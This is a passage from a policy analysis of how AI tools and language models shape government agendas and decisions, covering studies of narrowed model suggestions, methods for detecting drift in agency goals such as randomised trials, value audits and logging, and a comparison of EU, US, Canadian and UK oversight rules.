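None of these participants was an official making a real decision. Few trials have tested language models with public servants, and those mostly measure the quality of the work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. On a document comprehension task, evaluators scored answers from staff with access to AI 17% higher, but results across the two tasks were mixed.

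In another trial, registered as *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, public servants worked on four fictional tasks, two with AI and two without, and other public servants graded the answers. In an experiment summarised by The Living Library, a digest of governance research, retired senior public servants judged briefing notes written by a person, by software, or by software with a human editor.

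A quality score would not show whether AI had changed which options officials considered. A briefing note recommending more inspections and one recommending a simpler form could both earn top marks. If AI led most staff to recommend inspections, average quality could rise while the advice became more uniform and moved towards one aim. To detect this, researchers would have to record which options each official considered with and without the tool.

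### The solutions that models name

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. They asked the models to give the best solution to climate change in one sentence, using 64 differently worded prompts and repeating each one 50 times.

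Post-training made the answers more alike. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the small untuned ones. For example, if an untuned model mentioned it in 10% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%. Mentions of political reform and alternative economic systems became much rarer.

When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning retraining for workers rose about 11-fold and those of mentioning a universal basic income about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22. Retraining puts the burden of change on poor people rather than on property owners, as landlord reform would. A department that took its options from these models could favour landlords without deciding to.

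EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a partly similar result from a study of four chatbots and nine environmental problems. The chatbots' answers favored modest policy changes over radical ones and played down the responsibility of businesses and investors. But a universal basic income is not a modest change, so narrowing the range of options does not always make models' suggestions more cautious.

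The study by Peter and colleagues probably exaggerates the effect on a policy team. It asked for the best solution in one sentence, which leaves room for only one or two ideas. A model asked for twenty options might include landlord reform further down the list. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and the baseline was untuned models, which no department would use, rather than the options that officials would have listed.

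*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. It took 195 debates from The New York Times, each with several short essays by invited writers, and gave the same questions to five leading models. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. For example, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended sensible hygiene without the anxiety.

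Asking each model for a varied set of essays greatly increased the share of unique arguments, to between 45% and 82% depending on the model. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, but all five together covered 73.9%. Their combined essays included almost every argument that several people had made and about two-thirds of those that only one person had made. They also included many arguments that none of the human writers had used. Asking for variety can therefore add arguments to a debate while still leaving out some that people would make.

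The gap might be smaller in government. Officials in one team have often read the same reports and worked for the same ministers, whereas newspaper editors tend to invite people who disagree. A policy option also has to be lawful and affordable, while a debate essay needs an interesting argument, and those limits would narrow the list of options whoever wrote it.

Researchers have paid less attention to how language models would divide public money. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) has four models allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany, and notes that earlier work had examined such decisions only indirectly.

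### Policy Atlas in two British departments

Nesta, a British innovation charity, built an AI tool called Policy Atlas that finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026), the developers' report on their own tool, describes pilots with 10 people at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the UK's health department, and interviews with current and former officials. According to the report, departments often start from a narrow set of familiar options, shaped by their own history and by what Britain has tried before. One former Cabinet Office official called British policy "parochial", and a Treasury economist wanted to use the tool to draw up a long list of possible measures.

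These interviews show that officials want wider lists of options, but they do not show that the tool produced such lists. Pilot users mostly praised the tool's speed and how easily they could see what other countries had done. Nesta did not report how many options teams considered with and without the tool, or whether any additional options reached a minister.

One user at the health department said that the tool saved a lot of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. If this one person's experience is typical, the order in which a tool lists options can affect which ones officials consider. Suppose an official has five days. She used to spend three finding four options and two weighing them, at half a day each. The tool finds twelve options in half a day, which leaves her time to weigh nine. She considers more than twice as many as before, but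 the order of the list determines which three she never reads properly. The order matters even more if she stops at the first option that is good enough.

A tool that searches for evidence also favours policies that somebody has tried and studied. This is usually helpful, but it puts a new idea from a local office at a disadvantage against a foreign programme with three published evaluations.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a very small pilot that used AI to generate and assess policy options. It concluded in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) that the results were a better start to a discussion than a blank page or the status quo, but this is a low bar and RAND was judging its own work. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared proposals on Chinese social security written by human researchers, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1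 and GPT-4o. It rated DeepSeek's proposals as more comprehensive and feasible than GPT-4o's, which suggests that a department's options could depend on which model it buys. The paper recommends that people define the problem, models generate options and experts evaluate them.

### Sorting public comments and federal rules

Language models can also shape an agenda before anyone asks for options. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. In 2025 it used the tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the tool sorted the responses by theme. The government reported that the results were almost identical to those officials produced by hand, and that the differences hardly affected the ranking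 of themes.

Agreement on the ranking is reassuring about common concerns. But ranking by frequency places a legal flaw noticed by one respondent below a complaint made by 900, and the rankings could agree even if the tool had missed the flaw. Human analysts reading 2,000 replies may miss it too. The government was assessing a tool it had built and wanted to use widely, so an independent test would be more convincing, especially one that checked whether the tool found rare but important points.

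The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, was using an AI tool to sort about 200,000 federal regulations. The team expected that about half could be eliminated because no statute required them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool to help make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times.

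The president had called for deregulation, so this change was mainly made on instruction. But sorting rules only by whether the law requires them was also a value judgement, because it gave no weight to what the rules achieve. Many statutes allow an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, and such a rule may prevent accidents or fraud. Officials could consider this later, but with 100,000 candidates for repeal they would have little time for each. The Post based its account on documents and people involved, and did not report how often the tool was wrong.

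### What American agencies use AI for

Agencies also help set the agenda by choosing which problems to build tools for. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, an article from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) examine the American government's inventory of its AI, which listed 3,611 uses for 2025. They argue that a significant share of government AI is used to detect fraud, rule-breaking and other risks. For instance, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 models to help review between 4 and 5 million claims a day. Meanwhile, eligible Americans go without more than $140bn in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard.

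The article doesn't count the uses aimed at fraud or those aimed at helping people claim, so it can't establish how unequal the two are. The inventory covers all kinds of AI, and roughly half of recent uses support internal functions such as finance and personnel. A count of tools is also a poor measure of their influence, since a model that scores millions of claims and one that a single team uses each month each count as one entry.

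Even so, such an imbalance is plausible, because an agency can report the money it recovered from wrongful payments but has no such figure for people who never finished a claim. A government can choose a different measure, as Wisconsin's licensing department did when it used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences. Sidhu and Merluzzi report that the department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. They credit AI with the shorter waits, but other changes at the department may have contributed to the increase.

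### Wider lists for each office and similar lists for all

Language models can increase the number of options each team considers while reducing the number considered across a whole government. Suppose ten councils each consider three ways to reduce homelessness, fifteen different ways in total. They then buy the same tool, which suggests the same six options to all of them. If the councils replace their own lists with the tool's, each considers six options instead of three, but together they consider six instead of fifteen. If each council writes its own list first and then adds the tool's, each considers more options than before, and the councils still consider all fifteen original options between them.

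Experiments on creative writing have found a pattern like the first one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which people who used GPT-4 for inspiration wrote short stories that were more creative but also more alike. Nobody has shown that the same happens to policy options in government, but it is reasonable to expect, given how often models from different companies gave the same argument in Kim and colleagues' debates.

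How much a government would lose by starting from a chatbot's list of options depends on how varied its own options were before. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls several occasions when four men from the same school made a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. Gilbert, who used to lead data science there, supports wider use of AI in policymaking. Even a standard chatbot list would probably be an improvement for a group like that. A team that normally spends months consulting prison staff, charities and former prisoners has more to lose.

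Shared tools could also weaken the checks between departments. Policy Atlas and Kanders suggest that their tool could in future help central teams find omissions in a department's proposals and help the Treasury test spending plans. If the department had used the same tool to write its proposal, both the proposal and the review could leave out an option that the tool tends to miss. A reviewer who used a different model, or began by phoning people in the field, would be more likely to notice the omission.

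The effect may grow as officials lose practice. An opinion article in Computer Weekly points out that policymakers have traditionally built up their first expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, which language models now do quickly. An experienced official can recall a policy that worked years ago and is missing from the model's list, but a recruit who has always started from such lists may not know of any other options.

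## Methods for detecting a change of goals

Staff may not notice that their agency's goals have changed. Green and Chen's participants were unaware of any shift in how they weighed risk, and a recruit who has always worked from a tool's list has no earlier practice for comparison. An overseer, such as an auditor or a legislative committee, therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on officials' own impressions. Several methods could provide some of this evidence, at very different costs. Most can detect that decisions or software have changed, but few can show whether officials' priorities changed or only their knowledge.

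### A dated statement of aims

The cheapest method is to write down what a tool is for before anyone uses it. "Reduce fraud while treating claimants fairly" is too vague, because almost any set of decisions would satisfy it. The invented benefits office could instead write that it counts the trouble an investigation causes an honest claimant as a loss of £600, and so investigates only when a claim is more likely than not to be wrongful. It could add twenty made-up borderline files, with the decision the director wants in each.

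The office would also keep a version history of the tool's objective, its thresholds and every action it can recommend, including who approved each change. The history has to cover recommendations separately from predictions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a fixed formula combined the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of misconduct, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. A county could make that formula harsher without changing the scores.

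With both a version history and a statement of the agency's intentions, an overseer can distinguish changes that nobody in authority approved from those that were instructed. A public version history would have immediately exposed ICE's removal of the release option. But these documents describe only the software and the agency's intentions, so they can't show whether caseworkers have begun to decide differently. Managers can also rewrite the statement to match what the tool has been doing, which is a good reason for an outside body to keep the earlier versions.

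Audits can also become a formality. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research suggesting that audits of hiring software in New York City could satisfy the city's law without fully assessing bias.

If an agency never wrote down its aims, an overseer can look at which results it publicizes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies six state and county systems partly by the measures that appear in budget requests and public reports. It counts money saved and violations detected as control, and people reached and harm prevented as support. If an agency moved from support measures to control measures over several years, its decisions would deserve a closer look, although it might only be telling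 legislators what they like to hear.

### Withholding or reframing the advice

An agency can hide a tool's advice in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions. The number of cases it needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power") and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people released without and with the advice, each group needs about

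7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. Detecting a fall in releases from 10% to 5% takes about 430 cases per group, whereas a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500. The invented office, with 40,000 claims a year, could run the larger trial. A small county court could not.

The interim Dane County data cover about 945 cases per group, enough to detect a change of five to six percentage points in the use of cash bail. The counts reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues also show why the overall rate is the wrong measure to track.

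| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail set without the advice | Cash bail set with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge moved towards the tool in both kinds of case. The two movements cancelled out, but agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0.

A trial like this also measures how often an official would have disagreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation, which an override rate does not. In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% with it. If the advice never caused a disagreement, it prevented about a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

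Hiding the advice removes information as well as influence, so a difference in decisions does not establish that priorities changed. A better test gives officials the same information about risk but presents it differently. The agency could tell half its judges a defendant's chance of missing court and the other half the chance of attending. Or it could show everyone the score but only some of them a recommendation. If decisions still differ, better information is a less likely explanation, though a recommendation can itself suggest that a risk is higher or lower than the official thought. Asking a separate group to estimate the risk, as Green and Chen did, would help to check whether the presentation changes those estimates.

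Withholding useful advice can hurt people. In *Better Together?*, a child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills found 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions among children whose cases came with a risk score. To measure that benefit, the researchers compared these children with a group that went without it.

### When officials carry the tool's influence with them

When a trial shows officials a tool's advice in some cases and hides it in others, officials can apply what they learn from the advice to the cases where it is hidden. Suppose the advice cuts releases from 10% to 5% in the cases where officials see it. They also learn which people the tool treats as risky, so releases fall to 6% in the cases where the advice is hidden. The trial would show a difference of only one percentage point, although the tool has cut releases by nearly half. Detecting that difference would take about 8,200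 cases per group, compared with about 430 for the full five-point drop.

This contamination is especially a problem for detecting goal drift, because a lasting change in an official's priorities would affect every case. The more completely officials adopted the tool's goals, the smaller the measured effect would be.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them. In one of their models, a judge starts following the tool only after seeing it in a large enough share of cases. A trial that showed the score in half of cases could therefore find no effect, even though the tool could have a large effect once the court used it in every case. In their other models, judges pay less attention to the tool as it produces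 more high-risk warnings or more visible mistakes. The measured effect therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the trial.

In Dane County's trial, advice in earlier cases could have affected later decisions, because a single judge handled all the cases and saw the advice only in those with even numbers. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect. That is mildly reassuring, but they could not compare this judge with one who had never used the tool. In the child-protection trial, families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. But the same pool of about 170 workers handled both groups, so they could still have applied what they learned in one group to the other.

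When advice on some cases may affect how officials decide others, the usual remedy is to randomise officials as well as cases. An agency could assign some officials to see the advice in none of their cases, others in half and others in all. Comparing the unadvised cases of the first two groups would measure how much the advice influences decisions in cases where officials don't see it. Raji and Liu note that researchers have rarely used such designs to study people working with algorithms.

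One reason may be the sample size required. Decisions by the same official tend to resemble each other, so each extra case adds less information. With *m* cases per official and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. At 100 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 430 cases per group to about 2,560, or 26 officials per group. The two groups together need 52 officials, and many offices don't have that many people doing the same job.

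### Inferring weights from a threshold

An overseer who can't run a trial may be able to work backwards from decisions to the values behind them. Suppose a judge detains a defendant whenever the expected harm of release exceeds the harm of detention. If *r* is the chance of misconduct, *M* the harm it would do and *D* the harm of detention, the judge detains when

*r* × *M* > *D*, or equally *r* > *D* / *M*.

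If the judge's threshold falls from 40% to 25%, *M*/*D* has risen from 2.5 to 4. The judge now acts as if misconduct were four times as bad as detention. (If detention counted as a harm only for people who would have behaved, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 3, so an overseer has to use the same formula every time.)

The calculation needs a good measure of risk and enough decisions near the threshold to locate it. It also assumes that the judge and the overseer estimate risk the same way. If judges with a threshold of 40% came to overestimate every risk by a factor of 1.6, they would start detaining people whose true risk was 25%. Their threshold would appear to have fallen although their values hadn't changed.

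*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates judges' preferences from their skill at predicting misconduct. It compares each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city with the city's risk tool at the same release rate. If a judge overrides the tool only because she prefers to release more or fewer people, her misconduct rate will match the tool's in this comparison. A higher misconduct rate means she predicts worse than the tool, and a lower one means she predicts better. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

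Courts see misconduct only among the people they release. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain, which indicates how those people behave.

An overseer could repeat the comparison each year. If the release rate fell while misconduct at any given release rate stayed the same, a change in preferences would be the more likely explanation. But the method treats preventing misconduct as the only legitimate reason to detain someone, so Virginia's judges, who spared young offenders because they thought them less to blame, would look like bad forecasters. A threshold can also move for a while without any lasting change of goals. The less skilled judges in the study became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for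 a serious violent crime while on release.

Overseers can apply the same reasoning to a tool's recommendations. Imai and colleagues asked what priorities would justify the advice in Dane County, and found that it might be needlessly severe unless the county gave enough weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. A county board could then say whether the county gives prevention that much weight.

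### Recovering the values behind an allocation

A threshold gives one ratio, but many programmes rank people by several characteristics and pursue several aims. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for these cases in *What Do Policies Value?* and call it a "value audit". Its premise is that if a programme helps a household that gains 10 ahead of one that gains 20, it acts as if each unit of gain were worth at least twice as much to the first household as to the second.

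The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. They first estimated how much each kind of household gained, based on the programme's effects on household consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. The government had chosen at random which villages would start earlier, so the researchers could compare 320 villages that joined in 1998 with 186 that waited until 2000.

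The second step is to find the values that best explain the programme's ranking. For each household, the method treats the worth of a payment as

*w* × (*b*₁ × change in consumption + *b*₂ × change in sickness + *b*₃ × change in missed school + *a*).

Here *w* is the weight the programme puts on that kind of household, the *b*s are the values it puts on each outcome, and *a* is the value of paying the household whatever happens next. A computer searches for the parameter values that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

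PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above others, but this does not by itself show favouritism, because the payments also raised their consumption more. After allowing for that difference, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the programme gave indigenous households a slightly lower weight than others.

In 2003 the government changed the scoring formula to give older and smaller households higher priority. The researchers ranked the same households using the new formula. In 2023 they also surveyed 429 Mexican residents about whom such a programme should favour. A positive number in this table means extra weight.

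| Characteristic | Weight implied in 1999 | Weight implied in 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional household member | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Household head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The new formula put positive weight on indigenous households and less extra weight on poor ones. This comparison comes close to what a test for goal drift should do, because both columns use the same households and estimated benefits, and only the ranking differs. Most of the weights shrank, which can happen if the model fits the second ranking less well, so it is safer to compare weights within a column. The weight on income was 1.8 times the weight on household size in 1999 and 0.8 times in 2003. The government ordered the new formula, but the weights can't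 show whether anyone intended the change for poor or indigenous households.

The result for indigenous households is fragile. The estimated 1999 weight turns positive if the researchers value consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, or if they use only the list of who qualified instead of the full ranking. In both cases, the weight is still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the raw ranking suggests. An overseer should be reluctant to announce a change of goals on the basis of one small weight crossing zero.

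The method also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that some characteristics must affect how much a household gains without being a reason to favour it. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that a household's exact mix of ages and sexes was such a characteristic. If officials did care about that mix, perhaps as a sign of neediness that the survey missed, the method could misclassify their concern for the needy as concern about consumption.

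Officials may also have been wrong about who gained. The method recovers values that fit a policy's actual effects, so officials who valued everyone equally but misjudged the benefits would appear to favour some people over others. Björkegren and colleagues see this as a reason to show officials the results and let them correct the policy. It also complicates detecting drift, because the weights could change when officials' beliefs about the benefits change, even if their goals stay the same.

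PROGRESA had data from an unusually good trial. But the benefits office would have to know how much each kind of claimant loses from an investigation and how much the public gains. Few agencies have measured such effects.

### Rerunning the list under rival objectives

Rerunning a tool on old files requires less data about people's lives. An agency ranks a fixed set of files with each new version of its tool and compares the results with lists of the same files ranked by other objectives. For the tax office, these might be the chance of an error, the amount owed and the amount net of audit costs, as in the studies of IRS audits. If 400 of the tool's top thousand cases used to appear on the list of the largest amounts owed and 700 now do, the tool has moved towards recovering money. A change in the caseload can't be the reason, because the files are the same.

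Running the old version of a tool on new files separates the effect of changes in the files from the effect of changes in the software. Suppose self-employed people made up 20% of investigations last year and 35% this year. If they would have made up 26% with last year's version running on this year's claims, six percentage points of the increase come from the claims and nine from the new software.

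Björkegren and colleagues ran a similar comparison for PROGRESA. Ranking households only for consumption would have put indigenous households much further up the list, while ranking only for schooling would have favoured richer and smaller households. The average results would have differed much less than the lists. Ranking only for consumption, for example, would have raised average consumption by about 1.6%, so an overseer who watched only the averages could easily miss a large change in who received the money.

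A rerun tests the tool, not the officials who use it, and covers only the objectives that somebody thought to include. It also requires the old software. If an agency rents the tool, the vendor may have deleted last year's version, so the contract should require the vendor to keep old versions.

### Logging options and effort

Most agencies record the decision, and some record whether it matched the recommendation. Detecting agenda-setting power would require a more detailed log. For one claim in the invented office, the log might show that the tool offered "investigate" and "request documents", in that order, and left out "phone the claimant", which the law allows. It would also show that the caseworker chose to investigate after forty seconds, that accepting took one click while rejecting would have required a written reason, and that the office was running version 3.2.

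Such a log lets an overseer test the effects of small changes. If rejections halve in the week after the office lengthens the rejection form, while the claims stay much the same, the extra effort of filling in the form is probably responsible. An overseer could also see that nobody has phoned a claimant since that option was removed from the screen.

The notes that child-protection teams kept in Grimon and Mills's trial served as a partial log. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They did so about equally often for high and low scores, so they were not consulting it only when a case looked serious. They also recorded concerns that the score left out, such as recent changes in a family. Without these notes, an overseer could not have told whether workers ignored the tool or considered it and disagreed.

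A steady fall in overrides is an ambiguous warning sign. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes an agency whose officers override less each year because deferring is faster and supervisors have come to treat the score as normal. Appeals also fall because people lose other ways of presenting evidence. The tool's accuracy and fairness measures stay good, and nobody breaks a written rule. But overrides would also fall if the tool improved. Hiding its advice in a small random share of cases would help to show which had happened.

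Logs are of little use for judging the quality of disagreement. In Angelova and colleagues' study, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. Staff who know that managers read the log may also accept recommendations just to keep their override rates low.

### Asking a language model the same question again

An overseer can question a language model thousands of times to see which options it suggests, since it has no fixed list to inspect. The benefits office could ask for ways to reduce wrongful payments, vary the wording and the order of the background facts, and record how often a help line appears and how high it ranks. The test needs as many answers as it would with people, but collecting them costs far less. Detecting a fall in mentions of a help line from 10% to 5% would take about 430 answers from before the fall and 430 from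 after. If each set came from only ten wordings, however, it would provide less information than 430 independent answers.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long the results of such an audit stay true. Models from five companies decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while Facchini varied only the founder's name and university. The test was run three times over 13 months, with 248,400 queries in all. Every model favoured founders from elite universities each time. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a significantly different pattern of results after a year, even though its name and the prompts had not changed. Its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

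Facchini could still test only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, in the same way. Providers had retired two of the others, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service used in the first audit. Their successors had the same preference at different strengths. Google later replaced the model behind one name, so requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to 3.8. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they gave less than promised in both cases Facchini could check.

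The experiment concerned private investment and a preference that may be economically justified, so its numbers don't carry over to policy advice, but its practical lessons probably do. An agency should record which version produced each answer and repeat its tests whenever the version changes, instead of once a year. It could also run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can replace it. Even then, repeated queries only show that the advice has changed, and officials may have ignored it both before and after the change.

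### Missing baselines, simultaneous changes and disputed goals

All these methods compare a later state with an earlier one, but agencies rarely measure anything before they introduce a tool. Facchini planned for repeated measurement only after the first audit. That audit had not recorded which version each provider served, so Facchini had to reconstruct this from old code and billing records. An agency without earlier measurements could ask staff from an office that does not use the tool to decide a sample of old files again. However, those staff would know today's rules and scandals, so their decisions would only approximate what the office used to do.

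Laws and leaders often change at the same time as software, partly because new leaders order new software. If a minister announces a crackdown in the week that version 4 arrives, either could cause a fall in releases. Introducing the new version in some offices before others helps separate the two, because offices still using the old version are also subject to the crackdown. This doesn't solve the problem if the software makes the crackdown easy to carry out, because the fall may then depend on both.

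Keeping more records won't always show whether goals have changed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI systems, sets out conditions under which no monitor that sees only a system's record can certify in every case that the system's goals haven't drifted. An office's log has a similar limit, since it can look the same whether staff agree with the tool or have given up arguing. The paper suggests linking records to outside judgements of success, which can support statistical guarantees about narrower kinds of drift. The benefits office's twenty borderline files would be a small version of this.

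Someone still has to decide the right answer for each of those files. Suppose half the caseworkers have always acted as if an honest claimant's trouble cost £200 and the other half as if it cost £1,000. A tool that brings them all to £600 changes how everyone decides but leaves the average unchanged. Whether the office's goals have changed depends on which caseworkers were applying the law correctly, and legislators who kept the law vague to get it passed may not want to say which were.

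## Whether present rules would reveal a change of goals

Keeping old software, logging options and sometimes withholding a tool's advice all cost money, so few agencies will do them unless required to. Present rules on government software mostly require an official who can overrule the tool, an assessment of possible harms or an entry in a public register. Three earlier cases can test how much these duties would reveal: ICE's removal of the release recommendation, the Home Office's practice of asking caseworkers for reasons only when they reject a recommendation, and the IRS's focus on overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

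### EU duties that start in December 2027

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in benefits, policing and migration. Those duties don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A system already in use when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

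The AI Act's rules on human oversight require that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias (full amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These rules should help an official who receives a bad recommendation, but they do not address actions the tool never shows.

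A public body must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs. It need not state the tool's objective or list the lawful actions the tool leaves out. The body reports the results to a regulator and updates them if it thinks something has changed. A manager who sees deleting an option as routine maintenance could therefore leave the assessment unchanged.

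The technical file that the developer must keep for regulators is more promising, because it has to record what the system is designed to optimise and is kept for ten years. Agencies have to keep the system's logs for only six months, which is too short to compare one year's decisions with the next. For most systems, the law also does not say whether the logs must include the options an official saw.

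### American rules and the "principal basis" test

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that AI used for bail, immigration detention or detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, but an agency can decide otherwise in writing and must then publish a summary of its reasons.

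Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they test and monitor their high-impact AI and assess its impact. The impact assessment states the tool's purpose and compares its expected benefits with the agency's existing process. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The assessment could show who approved an objective, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish it.

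Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI every year. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses, of which 445, or about one in eight, were high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). But people affected by a tool may never learn that an agency used it on them. A 2024 memo required agencies to notify people and let them opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*).

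Whether an AI tool is high-impact depends largely on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) concludes that AI used to screen résumés or summarise candidates is generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. This is the personnel office's opinion, not a ruling by the budget office, and agencies remain responsible for their own decisions.

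The condition is that the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents, which is stricter than requiring a person to sign off. But a written explanation can't show that she would have reached that result without the tool, and the personnel office does not ask agencies to check by hiding the tool's output in some cases.

Independent review also protects mainly the applicants whose files an official reads. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully studies the top 30. She may use her own judgement to choose among those 30, but the ranking has already excluded the other 470. The personnel office wants agencies to check samples of the AI's output, especially where it would remove someone from consideration. Those checks could catch an application that the tool had processed incorrectly, but if the ranking puts too much weight on formal qualifications,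 every sampled file could be ranked correctly according to the tool's criteria.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without an agency considering it high-impact. Anex-Ries said many agencies had used the same reasoning in their inventories. The budget office's description of AI risk covers tools that merely inform a decision, including those whose influence officials don't notice, but its stricter duties don't extend that far.

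### Canada's directive and Britain's transparency records

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It applies to rules written by hand as well as to machine learning. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The department must update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. Higher levels bring more duties, such as expert review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

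The directive also requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. Canada has a separate public register of federal AI, but a study cited by Gaikwad and colleagues describes it as making systems visible without giving people a way to contest them.

In Britain, central departments must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Each record describes the tool's purpose, its output, its place in the decision and how staff review that output. The government made the standard mandatory by policy in 2024, so a department that publishes nothing faces no statutory penalty. Departments may also withhold details on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, as DWP did for its advances model.

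### Three cases under four regimes

In this table, each regime applies to an equivalent tool in its own territory, and the EU's duties have already started.

| Regime | Release option removed | Rejecting takes more effort than accepting | Audit objective chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No | To regulators, if the tool is high-risk |
| US memo and inventory | Probably not | No | Inside the agency, if the memo covers the tool |
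| Canada's directive | Probably | Unlikely | In outline, if it covers audit selection |
| UK transparency records | Perhaps, unless withheld | Only if volunteered | In outline, unless withheld |

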